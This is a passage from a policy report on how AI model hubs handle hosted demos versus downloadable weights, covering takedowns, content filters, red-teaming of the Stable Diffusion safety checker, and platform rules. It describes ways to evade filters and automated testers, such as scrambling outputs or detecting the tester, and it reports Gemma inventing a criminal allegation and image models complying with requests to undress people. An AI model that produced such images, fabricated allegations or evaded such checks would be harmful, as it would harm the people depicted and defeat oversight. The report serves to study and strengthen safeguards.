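When Meta closed the Galactica demo, its team lost a way to learn what scientists would ask a language model, which it had wanted to find out. How much the public lost depended on whether people could run a given version themselves. The smallest version, with 125 million parameters, would run on almost any computer, but the largest, with 120 billion, would need about 288 GB of memory at 16 bits, far more than a home computer has. The files are still on Hugging Face, where the page for the largest version, Facebook's *GALACTICA 120 B*, showed 701 downloads in a month in mid-2026. The page lists ways for people to run the model themselves but no company that hosts it.

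OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the demo closed, giving people who just wanted fluent answers to scientific questions a better option. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI warned users about this at launch and kept the service running.

Criticism of the hosted demo led Meta to restrict access to the files of its next model. When Meta introduced Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun replied that people "threw vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a language model available to everyone. Within about a week of Llama's introduction, somebody leaked the weights on 4chan.

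### Alpaca

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, which they made by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The whole process cost less than $600. The researchers published the data and the training recipe and opened a demo, but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

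Unusually, Alpaca's developers assessed the demo as a risk in its own right. They wrote that it could spread harmful content more widely and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They therefore filtered it with OpenAI's moderation tool and put a statistical watermark in its output to give others some chance of recognising Alpaca's text. They also restricted the demo to non-commercial use.

They closed it about a week later and gave three reasons: the demo had mostly done its job of publicising the research, it cost money to host, and its content filters were inadequate. Safety and cost are hard to separate here, because a university group that has already publicised its research has little reason to pay for a demo, and even less if it must first build a better filter.

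The code for Stanford's Alpaca model stayed public. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that a spin-off soon had a live demo on Hugging Face. The Stanford team later released the weights too, as a file that people can combine with Meta's original weights to recreate the model (tatsu-lab, *Stanford Alpaca-7B*).

Taori and colleagues closed a demo that had a weak filter, then released weights that had none. They had already acknowledged that people could get round the filter and the watermark once they had the weights, or by training a similar model. But they argued that the recipe was so simple that releasing the weights as well would increase the risk only slightly. On that reasoning, closing the demo could still help by keeping out people who would never run a model themselves, and it certainly stopped Stanford's own servers from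 producing the harmful text. However, those people could use the spin-off demo instead.

### Gemma in AI Studio

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight language models. Until late 2025, people could try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, which worked much like a hosted demo. Then Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented a criminal allegation against her. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, the model described an incident in a 1987 election campaign and gave links to news stories. The campaign was actually in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

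Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio. According to *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, Google said it had seen "non-developers" asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API. VentureBeat, which dates the announcement to 31 October, reports that AI Studio already required users to attest that they were developers, but by Google's account other people had used it anyway.

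In a second letter, published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn rejected Google's view that the removal had sufficiently reduced the risk. She argued that it did "nothing" to stop developers who had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications.

The letter's "nothing" is too strong, because this kind of harm requires someone to ask a question and believe the answer, and a free page on Google's own site probably attracted many people inclined to do both. The letter is right that the model remained in wide use, and people who encounter Gemma inside somebody else's application may not know which model they are using. Blackburn's better argument was that Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, didn't invent an allegation when asked the same question, so Google could apparently have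 improved the answers without closing the page.

Embarrassment probably explains the timing of the removal. Google already knew the model made things up, and one of its executives had told a Senate hearing that such errors were a known issue, but the company acted only after a senator wrote to its chief executive. Saving money doesn't explain the removal, because Google went on running the model for developers.

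The change didn't last. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 and made its two larger versions available in AI Studio on the first day, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The weights were again free to download from Hugging Face and elsewhere, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. In her November letter, Blackburn had put Gemma's reach at more than 200 million "people", though the figure almost certainly counts downloads. By April the total was over 400 million, so the episode evidently did little to slow the spread of the files.

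Hosted access to the older models later shrank further. By May 2026, users in the forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* were getting errors when they requested Gemma 3 through the API, while Gemma 4 still worked. Google may simply have retired an old model. One user wanted Gemma 3 back because it had handled their tasks so well, though they could presumably have downloaded it instead.

### Widgets that authors switched off for other reasons

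These four cases attracted publicity, but authors and Hugging Face staff have switched off many other widgets without anyone outside noticing, often for reasons unrelated to misuse.

T0 and T0pp are language models from BigScience, an open research collaboration. In November 2022, a member proposed a one-line change to disable the inference widget on T0pp's page and gave the reason only in the title, *Disable inference widget as we don't host it yet* (TimeRobber, 2022). The same member proposed a matching change for T0, *Disable inference widget as we don't host it for now*, and BigScience adopted both in January 2023. No computer was running either model for the widget, so an input box would have been useless.

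A developer whose model classifies scientific papers had a different complaint. The widget's default example, "I like you. I love you", was unrelated to scientific papers and misled visitors about the model. The widget also couldn't prepare the input the way the model needed. The developer wanted to protect the model's reputation, and a better example might have solved the first problem but not the second.

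Sometimes no reason is given. The change history of BLOOMZ, another BigScience model, shows that lhoestq and olivierdehaene (2023), both Hugging Face staff, turned its widget on in March 2023 and off again in May. olivierdehaene's proposal to turn it off, *disable inference API*, contains only the change itself. Cost is only a guess, though a reasonable one, because BLOOMZ is very large and therefore expensive to run.

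The number of disabled widgets therefore doesn't measure how seriously authors take safety. Counting them would group T0 with GPT-4chan and leave out authors who kept the widget on but trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The count has become even less useful now that inference providers, rather than authors, decide which models get a widget.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned all model files made to reproduce the likeness of a real person, whether or not anyone had used them for sexual images. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The site had tightened several other rules under the same pressure. 404 Media had been documenting the use of these models to make NCII for some time, but the threat to Civitai's ability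 to take payments was more recent.

404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of such images "at least temporarily". Earlier that month, before the ban was announced, it had become clear that payment processors were forcing changes, and some Civitai users began organising on the chat service Discord to save models they expected to lose. The effort sped up after Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the deletions. Members shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches.

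Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, 404 Media had used their list to find copies of more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of the total, and the people archiving them were still adding more. Those copies could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use if people saved the most popular ones first.

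The copies were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. To find one, people had to know about a separate website where the archivists matched the deleted models to their copies. This would stop a curious beginner more often than a member of the Discord group. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models.

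404 Media doesn't say whether people could still run the copies with one click, as they could in Civitai's generator. Most of the copies probably had no widget, because providers that serve LoRAs in bulk through Hugging Face find them by their tags, and uploaders who wanted to hide files had good reason to omit the tags. Some may have kept them, though. Even without a widget, a user could have built a Space that loaded the files or found another service that accepts files stored on Hugging Face. A researcher with the Zurich list could check the copies' pages for widgets and linked Spaces in a few hours.

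Civitai set out to delete files, but thousands of them survived. If most of the copies did lack a widget, the ban's effect on those models was close to switching off a demo and leaving the weights up, except that the weights also became harder to find. People with a suitable computer and the right contacts lost little. Nobody has counted how many people who had depended on Civitai's generator gave up.

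### Singing models of Xi Jinping

In 2023, Hugging Face also removed a model and a demo together. They apparently let users make recordings of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing. The demo, a Space, had a name that alluded to Winnie-the-Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi.

Hugging Face based the model's takedown on the licence of the voice-conversion software behind it, which prohibits political and religious uses. As Gorwa and Veale recount, the company published a takedown request dated 22 August 2023 with parts blacked out. After journalists reported on a draft of their paper, Hugging Face revealed more of the text and said the rightsholder had made the request. It published no request for the Space.

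404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice were still on the site. A Hugging Face co-founder had removed one of the Xi items, citing both the licence and the company's terms, which forbid impersonating people without their consent. Those terms apply to Biden as much as to Xi, but the licence might explain why the Biden models stayed up, if they used other software.

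Complaints may also explain why identical models were treated differently, since a company that acts only when somebody objects will do this without any political motive. But China had recently blocked Hugging Face, and it's unclear whether officials played any part in the removals. GitHub, a site for sharing software, received similar demands from China in 2021 over speech synthesisers that imitated Xi. Many of them remained accessible from Europe, so GitHub seems to have refused to remove those worldwide.

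Neither the licence nor the rule on impersonation depends on how easy a model is to run, so Hugging Face had no reason to treat the Space more strictly than the files. The removals are a poor guide to risk because they partly reflect who complained, much as a count of disabled widgets does.

The table lists the cases in order of date. The reasons are judgements based on what the organisations said and when they acted.

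| Case | What went | What stayed | Most likely reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | The widget, then all access on Hugging Face | At first the files; later only copies elsewhere | Safety, under public criticism | Over 1,400 downloads before the block; later imitations |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Meta's demo | The files | Embarrassment and concern about misleading visitors | ChatGPT two weeks later; Meta restricted access to Llama's weights |
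| T0 and T0pp, proposed November 2022 | The widgets | The files | Nobody was hosting the models | No known effect on misuse |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | Stanford's demo | Code, data and recipe | Cost and weak filters, with publicity already achieved | A spin-off demo; Stanford later released the weights |
| BLOOMZ, May 2023 | The widget | The files | None given; perhaps cost | No known effect on misuse |
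| Xi Jinping singing models, 2023 | A model and a Space | Similar models of Joe Biden | A licence complaint; political pressure is possible | Hugging Face disclosed more of the request after press reports |
| Models of real people, May 2025 | At least 50,000 models on Civitai | Users' own copies | Payment processors and new laws | Users copied over 5,000 to Hugging Face, probably mostly without a widget |
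| Gemma, October 2025 | Access in AI Studio | The weights and the programming interface | Embarrassment after a senator's complaint | Gemma 4 appeared in AI Studio five months later |

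## Can a hub filter its demos instead of switching them off?

A filter blocks some requests and lets the rest through, so it can reduce misuse of a demo without closing it to everyone. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress a person in a photograph, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Google and OpenAI each control their own model and the page where people use it. On a hub, the model, the page and the computers often belong to different people, so it is less obvious who should run a filter and where.

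### Where a control can sit

A hub can check the prompt or uploaded photograph before running the model, which saves the cost of generating an image that nobody will receive. In December 2023, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media tested the new rule and found that it blocked requests for two famous singers but allowed requests for other celebrities. A list of names is even less useful on an image editor, because a user can upload a classmate's photograph without typing her name. The decoy Spaces also received requests in 33 languages, so a list of English terms would have missed some of them.

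A host can also change a suspicious request instead of refusing it. In the same week, Civitai introduced an add-on that steered its generator away from depicting children, and applied it automatically to any prompt with a mature theme. By the evening of 5 December, Civitai had used it on more than 1.4 million images. The add-on makes a bad result less likely, but it doesn't check the finished image.

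An output filter checks the finished picture, so the wording and language of the prompt don't matter. But the host pays for the GPU time even when it withholds the picture.

A hub can also test each demo, before or after publication, by sending it sample requests. App stores already review what they publish, but this has worked poorly for nudifying apps, which Apple and Google both prohibit. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 of these apps. Apps that the stores later removed kept working on the test phones. By contrast, a hosted demo stops working for everyone when the host stops running it.

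Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is harder, because a successful test would create the material. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a model's parameters and internal workings for signs that it was trained on such images, without generating any. The method still needs controlled experiments.

Finally, a hub can limit who uses a demo by requiring an account, a minimum age or a payment. These limits don't detect abusive requests, but if accounts are required, the hub can suspend the account of someone who makes them. Age limits work only as well as they are enforced, and the Tech Transparency Project could download dozens of the apps with its test accounts whether or not parental controls were on. Hugging Face would have trouble keeping out someone whose requests it had refused, because people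 can use ZeroGPU Spaces without an account.

### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker works

The first public release of Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, included an output filter called the safety checker. Its developers hadn't documented how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed the method from the public code.

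The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. CLIP gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The checker can therefore compare a picture with a phrase:

1. Stable Diffusion makes a picture from the prompt.
2. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, e.
3. The checker compares e with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a phrase for nudity or sexual content. It measures their cosine similarity, (e · cᵢ) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖cᵢ‖), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.
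4. Each phrase has its own threshold. If the similarity to any phrase is above its threshold, the user gets a black image instead of the picture.

The checker also stores three "special care" embeddings that represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

The developers published the embeddings but not the phrases behind them, and told Rando and colleagues they wanted to spare users the explicit language. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly by running a long list of sexual words through CLIP to look for matches. None of the phrases concerned violence, and the checker let through violent pictures, including some of children. Someone who added the checker to a demo in 2022 could easily have assumed that it covered more than it did.

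The checker also made mistakes with sexual content, which it did cover. The researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked eight of fifteen attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the stored phrases, for reasons unrelated to nudity. The checker also often missed explicit content that was only one element of a detailed scene. These individual examples don't give an overall error rate.

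On an image editor, the checker has a more basic limitation because it detects nudity and has no information about consent. It isn't given the photograph that the visitor uploaded. It would probably block someone restoring a scan of a nude painting, and it might pass a degrading picture of a real woman who was still dressed.

Rando and colleagues argue that removing sexual images from a model's training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. That would help with the base models on a hub, but users can restore a model's ability to make sexual images by training it further or adding a LoRA.

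### Newer filters

Some of the checker's mistakes come from comparing a picture with one phrase at a time. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a filter that compares prompts with whole sets of harmful and harmless concepts. Before the comparison, a small extra network rearranges the prompts' CLIP embeddings to separate safe from unsafe meanings. A prompt about a marble nude in a museum, for example, may be close to nudity but also close to many harmless prompts about art. CLIP stays unchanged, so a host could add the network with little extra work.

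Even an accurate classifier of sexual content can't detect whether a picture shows a real person. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note from AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) propose comparing faces as well. Their method flags a result only if it is sexual and its face matches the one in the uploaded photograph. Open-source software exists for both steps. The method would let an adult site generate sexual images of invented people while still catching the typical request to undress someone.

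Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge the filter's weaknesses. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and any threshold will miss some cases or flag some innocent ones. Visitors to the decoys also asked for sexualised pictures of clothed women, which a nudity detector can miss. If a visitor names a celebrity without uploading a photograph, there is no face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition for such cases, though few of the requests to the decoys concerned public figures.

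Face matching would also flag pictures of AI-generated people and of visitors themselves, because a match shows only that the model kept the same person in the picture. The hub could accept these false alarms and refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded picture. This rule would be simpler, and few people with a legitimate purpose would lose much by it.

### How many Spaces have a filter?

Almost none of the popular image and video Spaces filter their content. In their code audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin found that only 3% checked the output and none checked what visitors submitted. Senator Hassan wrote in her letter for the Joint Economic Committee that nearly 500 Spaces were reviewed, so about fifteen would have had a filter.

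The few Spaces with a filter mostly used the Stable Diffusion safety checker. In the example that Bouchaud and Semenzin reproduce, the Space generates the picture, runs the checker, and either returns the picture or suggests that the visitor try another idea. The check takes only a few lines of code, so difficulty doesn't explain why few authors include it. Many may not have thought about misuse, and an author gains nothing from a filter that annoys visitors.

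The audit left out private and gated Spaces, and GLM-5.2, the language model that read the code, may have misread some of it. But even if the model missed as many filters as it found, about 94% of the audited Spaces would still have had none.

A Space doesn't need a filter if its model refuses abusive requests by itself, but seven of the nine leading image-editing models that the researchers tested did not refuse. The researchers sent each model only one request, which shows that those seven will undress someone in an image but not how often. The other two might have complied with different wording, which the researchers deliberately didn't try. The nine were the most prominent models rather than a random sample, so the result may not hold for obscure ones, though prominent models matter most to a casual visitor. Most of them would need a safeguard from the Space or the hub, and the audit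 suggests that Spaces seldom provide one.

### Could Hugging Face filter every Space?

According to a WIRED article that Hassan cited in the Joint Economic Committee letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that, for technical reasons, it couldn't screen what every visitor to the site asks for or check everything the demos produce. Hassan asked whether it had tried either measure and what exactly had prevented it. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has answered.

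Hugging Face has a point about Spaces, because a Space can run almost any program. A Space may return a picture as an ordinary image file, send it in pieces, draw it in the visitor's browser, or pass the prompt to a model on another company's computers. Hugging Face runs the machine and could inspect the data going in and out, but it can't write one filter that recognises a picture in every form a program might give it. An author could also evade a filter by scrambling the picture on the server and unscrambling it in the browser.

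The objection is much weaker for widgets. Their requests all pass through Hugging Face's router, which needs the task and the provider to deliver the prompt and return the result. The company could run a classifier there. It would have to examine content that it now relays without storing, but it could discard each picture after the check.

It is also weaker for the Spaces that most people use. According to Bouchaud and Faddoul, 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, Hugging Face's own toolkit. The company could add a check, on by default, to Gradio's standard components for uploading and displaying pictures. Gradio is open source, so a determined author could remove the check, but most authors who have no filter today probably aren't determined to avoid one.

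Bouchaud and Faddoul's August 2026 prototype uses a different feature of Gradio to test image-editing Spaces automatically. Almost any Gradio app has a programming interface, so a program can send it requests without opening the web page. On the project's page, Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation called such a testing system technically feasible and "a substantial mitigation".

The prototype tests what a Space can do rather than filtering visitors' requests, so it supports a narrower claim than the one Hugging Face rejected. AI Forensics could be right that the hub can find most of the dangerous Spaces, even if Hugging Face is right that no single filter would work on every Space. The note doesn't give the number of Spaces tested or any error rates, so it doesn't show how well the prototype works.

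Arbitrary code also makes testing less reliable. An author can change the program after it passes, or write it to detect the tester and return only harmless output. If a Space forwards prompts to an outside service, its behaviour can change without any change to its code. Authors could also avoid tests by no longer using Gradio. Hugging Face could handle some of these problems better than outsiders, because it stores the code of every Space and knows when an author edits it. It could repeat the test after each edit and at random times, from ordinary-looking accounts.

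The cost of testing shouldn't be an obstacle. Ten test requests of ten seconds each use 100 seconds of GPU time, worth about $0.17 at the price Hugging Face charges visitors for extra time, so testing 10,000 Spaces would cost about $1,700. A Space that complied with only one abusive request in ten would pass a ten-request test about a third of the time, but it would frustrate most people trying to misuse it.

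Deciding what to do with the results is harder. If seven of the nine leading editing models will undress someone on request, a thorough test would flag most of the popular image editors on the site. Deleting them all would take away many ordinary uses. Hugging Face could instead tell the owners of flagged Spaces to add an output filter, and withdraw free GPU time or search visibility from those who refuse. It would need only a test that works on most Spaces and a willingness to act on the results, not a universal filter.

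### A supplier's filter on Civitai

A company that supplies a hub's computing power can also add a filter, but the filter lasts only as long as the business relationship. OctoML added one to Civitai's generator in December 2023, days after 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the pictures could count as child pornography.

The filter was crude. It blocked a request for a nude woman that named no one, so it also stopped sexual pictures of invented adults. A Civitai community manager called it "very conservative" and expected it to block safe pictures too. Civitai told users to send complaints through OctoML's contact form.

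OctoML then ended the contract. By Saturday morning, less than a week after the investigation came out, Civitai announced a potential new supplier and told users that sexual images could be back the next day. OctoML had stopped its own machines from making the pictures, but any supplier with looser rules could take over the work. Civitai's own prompt filter let more through, but it would have stayed in place when the supplier changed.

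The same weakness can appear within a single company if it filters its web demo but lets programmers turn the filter off. A developer building a medical application may have good reason to turn it off, because they may need pictures that a nudity filter would block and may have a more suitable check of their own. But the operator of a nudifying website could also buy the unfiltered service and put a simple page in front of it, which would let people with no technical skills use the same model without a filter.

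In a Gradio Space, the web page and the programming interface normally call the same function, so a check inside that function covers both. A check that runs only in the visitor's browser doesn't stop someone who sends requests from a script. Anyone who duplicates a public Space can also delete the check from the copy, so an author's filter protects only that author's Space. A test by the hub could catch the unfiltered copies.

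### Missed cases and false alarms

How well a filter works in practice depends on how many of the requests are abusive. Let p be the abusive share of requests, r the share of abusive requests that the filter blocks, and f the share of ordinary requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of its blocks that are correct is then:

pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a filter blocks 90% of abusive requests and 5% of ordinary ones. These rates are invented, because the filters above have no published rates for this kind of use. The table applies them to 10,000 requests to three image editors. In the first, 61% of requests are abusive, roughly the share of requests to the decoy Spaces that sought to sexualise the person pictured. The shares for the other two are guesses at what a better-known editor might receive.

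| Abusive share of requests | Abusive requests that get through | Ordinary requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Further ordinary requests lost per further abusive one stopped, if the hub closes the demo instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 610 | 195 | 97% | 6 |
| 5% | 50 | 475 | 49% | 180 |
| 1% | 10 | 495 | 15% | 940 |

On the first editor, nearly every block is correct, but the filter still lets through 610 abusive requests. On the third, it lets through only ten, but more than five out of six of the requests it blocks are ordinary. A hub could loosen the filter on an editor like the third, though it would then miss more abuse.

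The table treats each request separately, but people try again. If each abusive request has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one picture. But a filter tends to make the same decision about similar requests, so repeating a request may not help much, while changing it substantially may help more.

A host that can recognise its users can limit these attempts. If it suspended an account after three blocked requests, the chance of getting a picture before suspension would fall to 27%. But a person making twenty ordinary edits would have about an 8% chance of losing the account because three were wrongly blocked. Human review of appeals would correct some of these mistakes, though somebody would have to pay for it. The rule would also have little effect on visitors who can start again without an account.

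### Filtering compared with removal

The last column of the table shows how many more ordinary requests the hub would block for each additional abusive one it stopped by closing the demo instead of filtering it. Closing the first editor would stop the remaining 610 abusive requests but block 3,705 more ordinary ones, or about six for each. That seems worthwhile, since a fake nude can do lasting damage and most people can remove a background elsewhere. The case for closing the third editor is much weaker, because it would block 940 more ordinary requests for each additional abusive one it stopped.

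These ratios overstate the benefit of closure, because many of the people it stops would make the abusive picture on another site. If only a quarter of them gave up, the ratio for the third editor would rise to about 3,800 ordinary requests blocked for each abusive picture prevented. But ordinary users can also go elsewhere, so many of those blocked requests would be an inconvenience rather than a loss.

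A filter also displaces people, since someone whose request it refuses has the same alternatives as someone whose demo has closed, including the nudifying websites. It may even displace slightly more of the determined users, who learn from a refusal that the page works but not for their purpose, and may look for the same editor without a filter. But the host of a filtered demo can still see what people ask for, and can use this to improve the filter or find repeat offenders.

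Filtering makes the least sense for a demo built for abuse. A Space that advertises undressing people in images gets few ordinary requests, so a filter that worked would block almost every request, and the hub may as well delete the Space.

For models that imitate one real person, filtering the demo has the same weakness as removing it, because people can still download the LoRA. Deleting the file is more direct, but copies can remain elsewhere, as copies of Civitai's banned models did on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that these copies were not difficult to find with the archivists' public search tool, so their obscure names are less of a barrier than they seem.

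## What do the hubs' own rules say about demos as opposed to files?

Hugging Face applies a single content policy to everything users publish, so the same bans cover a model's files and a Space that runs them. Civitai has extra rules for pictures that people make in its generator. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, doesn't run models for visitors, so its rules concern what people upload and how they present it. When Gorwa and Veale compared policies in November 2023, Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than the use and output of models, while Civitai's and those of Replicate, which mainly sells hosted runs, did not. Civitai has since banned model files of real people.

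| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub | Replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do the rules cover? | Models, datasets, Spaces and comments | Model files, plus prompts and pictures in the generator | Projects and their documentation, plus sexual images | Uses and outputs, as of November 2023 |
| Can a model be downloadable but not runnable on the site? | Yes, and most are | Yes, if its creator keeps it out of the generator | Always, since GitHub runs no models for visitors | A model that Replicate drops may still be downloadable elsewhere |
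| Who can add safeguards to a run? | The Space's author, the inference provider or Hugging Face | Civitai and its suppliers | Whoever runs the model elsewhere | Replicate, which controls the computers |

### One policy for files and Spaces

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, hardly mentioned moderation. After the dispute over GPT-4chan, the company published a policy in August 2022 that set clear rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited feedback. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company dropped this distinction in June 2023.

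Hugging Face's current policy bans sexual content used for harassment or "created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, records this wording in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face can remove such content, disable access to it or suspend the user's account.

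These bans probably also cover the pictures a Space makes. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) define content as any material "posted, displayed, or accessed" on the site, and a Space displays its picture to the visitor even if nobody else sees it. The terms are less clear about who has broken the rule. They make users responsible for what they make available and for whatever results from their use of the services, so the visitor, the Space's author or both could be responsible. Suspending accounts also has no effect on a visitor who never opened one.

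The same terms let Hugging Face suspend any part of its services, with or without notice. The company could therefore stop running a model but leave its files up, as it did at first with GPT-4chan, without writing a new rule.

Uploaders have only a narrow duty to reduce misuse. According to ConductAtlas, before uploading anything they must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause doesn't mention sexual images of adults. ConductAtlas also labels it as one for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone.

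Where the duty applies, it covers Spaces as well as files, but the appropriate steps would differ. Someone publishing an image-editing Space could add a filter, whereas someone uploading weights would have to change the model. The clause seems to have had little effect on Spaces so far, since hardly any of the popular ones that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited had a filter.

### Warnings and gates

In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face bases its approach on two kinds of consent: users' consent to what they see, and people's consent to how they are represented. The "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag protects the first, and the ban on non-consensual sexual content protects the second.

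According to ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*, an uploader adds the tag to a model's description, and visitors then see a warning that they can click through without an age check. The tag doesn't protect a woman whose likeness the model reproduces, and it may help people find such models, just as searching for Spaces tagged "not safe for work" helped people find undressing tools.

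Gating is stronger. The author can require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading the files. Gorwa and Veale note that an explicit agreement like this generally binds users more firmly than terms they never have to click on.

A gate on a model's files doesn't necessarily control a demo, though. If a Space's creator has access to a gated model, the Space could run it for visitors who have never seen the conditions. The gate would then slow down people who install the model themselves but not people who use the demo, which is the easiest route.

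A model's licence might forbid some uses of a demo. Hugging Face's policy restricts content that violates an applicable licence, and many licences limit how people may use a model as well as how they may share it. The OpenRAIL licences, for example, withdraw permission from anyone who uses the model to make realistic depictions of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. The share of Hugging Face's model repositories with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. Such a licence applies to a demo as much as to a download, but somebody has to notice the breach. Hugging Face also accepts any licence an uploader chooses, however vague.

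### When an inference provider runs the model

A visitor who uses a widget is probably subject to two sets of rules. Hugging Face's terms cover the use of its website, while the provider's terms cover what its computers will generate and what data it keeps. Replicate is one of these providers, so its rules can affect a request that someone makes on a Hugging Face page. Hugging Face's 2022 terms do little to clarify who is responsible for what, because they predate the current arrangement with outside providers and describe running models through a programming interface as one of Hugging Face's own services.

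The division makes enforcement harder. A provider can refuse a request or drop a model, but Hugging Face bills the visitor, who may have no account with the provider. In that case, only Hugging Face can suspend the visitor. Hugging Face doesn't store the prompts it relays, so it normally wouldn't know whom to suspend unless the provider told it.

In a letter for the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face who is responsible for preventing misuse of its hosted tools: the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer or an outside provider. She also asked what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public. Both questions are hard to answer from the published rules.

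### Civitai's rules for its generator

Civitai's rules distinguish running a model from downloading it more clearly than the other hubs' rules do. When someone runs a model on the site, Civitai can block the prompt, withhold the picture, and require a purchased type of Buzz, the site's currency, for sexual images. None of this applies to someone who downloads the model and runs it at home. The purchase requirement makes generating sexual images on the site less anonymous, because buying Buzz normally leaves a payment record.

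Civitai is stricter than Hugging Face about model files of real people, because it bans any model made to reproduce a real person's likeness, while Hugging Face's rule concerns sexual content and consent. A LoRA of an actress with no sexual label therefore breaks Civitai's rule but not obviously Hugging Face's. 404 Media found copies of models banned by Civitai on Hugging Face, and pointed out that they produce sexual pictures only if people choose to make them. The difference in rules may help explain why Hugging Face left many of the copies up, although some had explicitly sexual file names and broke its rule too.

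### GitHub's rule on tools for deepfakes

In 2024 GitHub introduced a rule on synthetic media tools. It bans projects built for making non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda with AI, as well as projects that promote these uses or even "suggest in any way" that people try them. Separate policies ban the images themselves, including sexually obscene computer-generated pictures and AI-generated depictions of sexualised minors.

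GitHub judges a tool by how its developers configured and marketed it, what the documentation tells users, which outside sites it links to, and what help the maintainers give. A link to an undressing website could count against a project even though GitHub doesn't run the website. But a face-swapping program with sober documentation would probably stay up, even if some people misuse it. Such programs also have harmless uses, including satire.

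The rule doesn't require anyone to add a safeguard. That suits a site that only stores code, since users could delete one from their own copy.

Developers have objected before when GitHub removed tools with both good and harmful uses. In 2021 it took down code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. But many security researchers were angry, because researchers regularly publish such code once a fix is available. Some also suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft. GitHub then drafted a rule against malware tools that support ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

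That compromise is close to the distinction between files and demos. GitHub tolerated the publication of a dangerous tool but did not want its own machines used in an attack. A hub could similarly agree to store an image editor for research and other uses but refuse to let its own GPUs be used to undress people. The parallel has limits, because security researchers need exploit code to test their defences, and few people have a comparable need for a model that makes nude pictures of one named woman.

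The objectors' concern also applies to the 2024 rule. The phrase "suggest in any way" is broad enough to worry researchers who study deepfake detection and have to document how a generator works. GitHub's promise to consider the whole context should protect most of them, but it leaves the decision to a moderator.

### Models as content and as tools

Gorwa and Veale explain that these rules are hard to write because a model is both content and a tool. A generative model can contain content from its training data, which it may reproduce. They cite research showing that GPT-J, the language model behind GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. If a simple prompt retrieves an illegal document from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that document. But the model is also a tool that can do thousands of other things, most of which its developer never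 considered.

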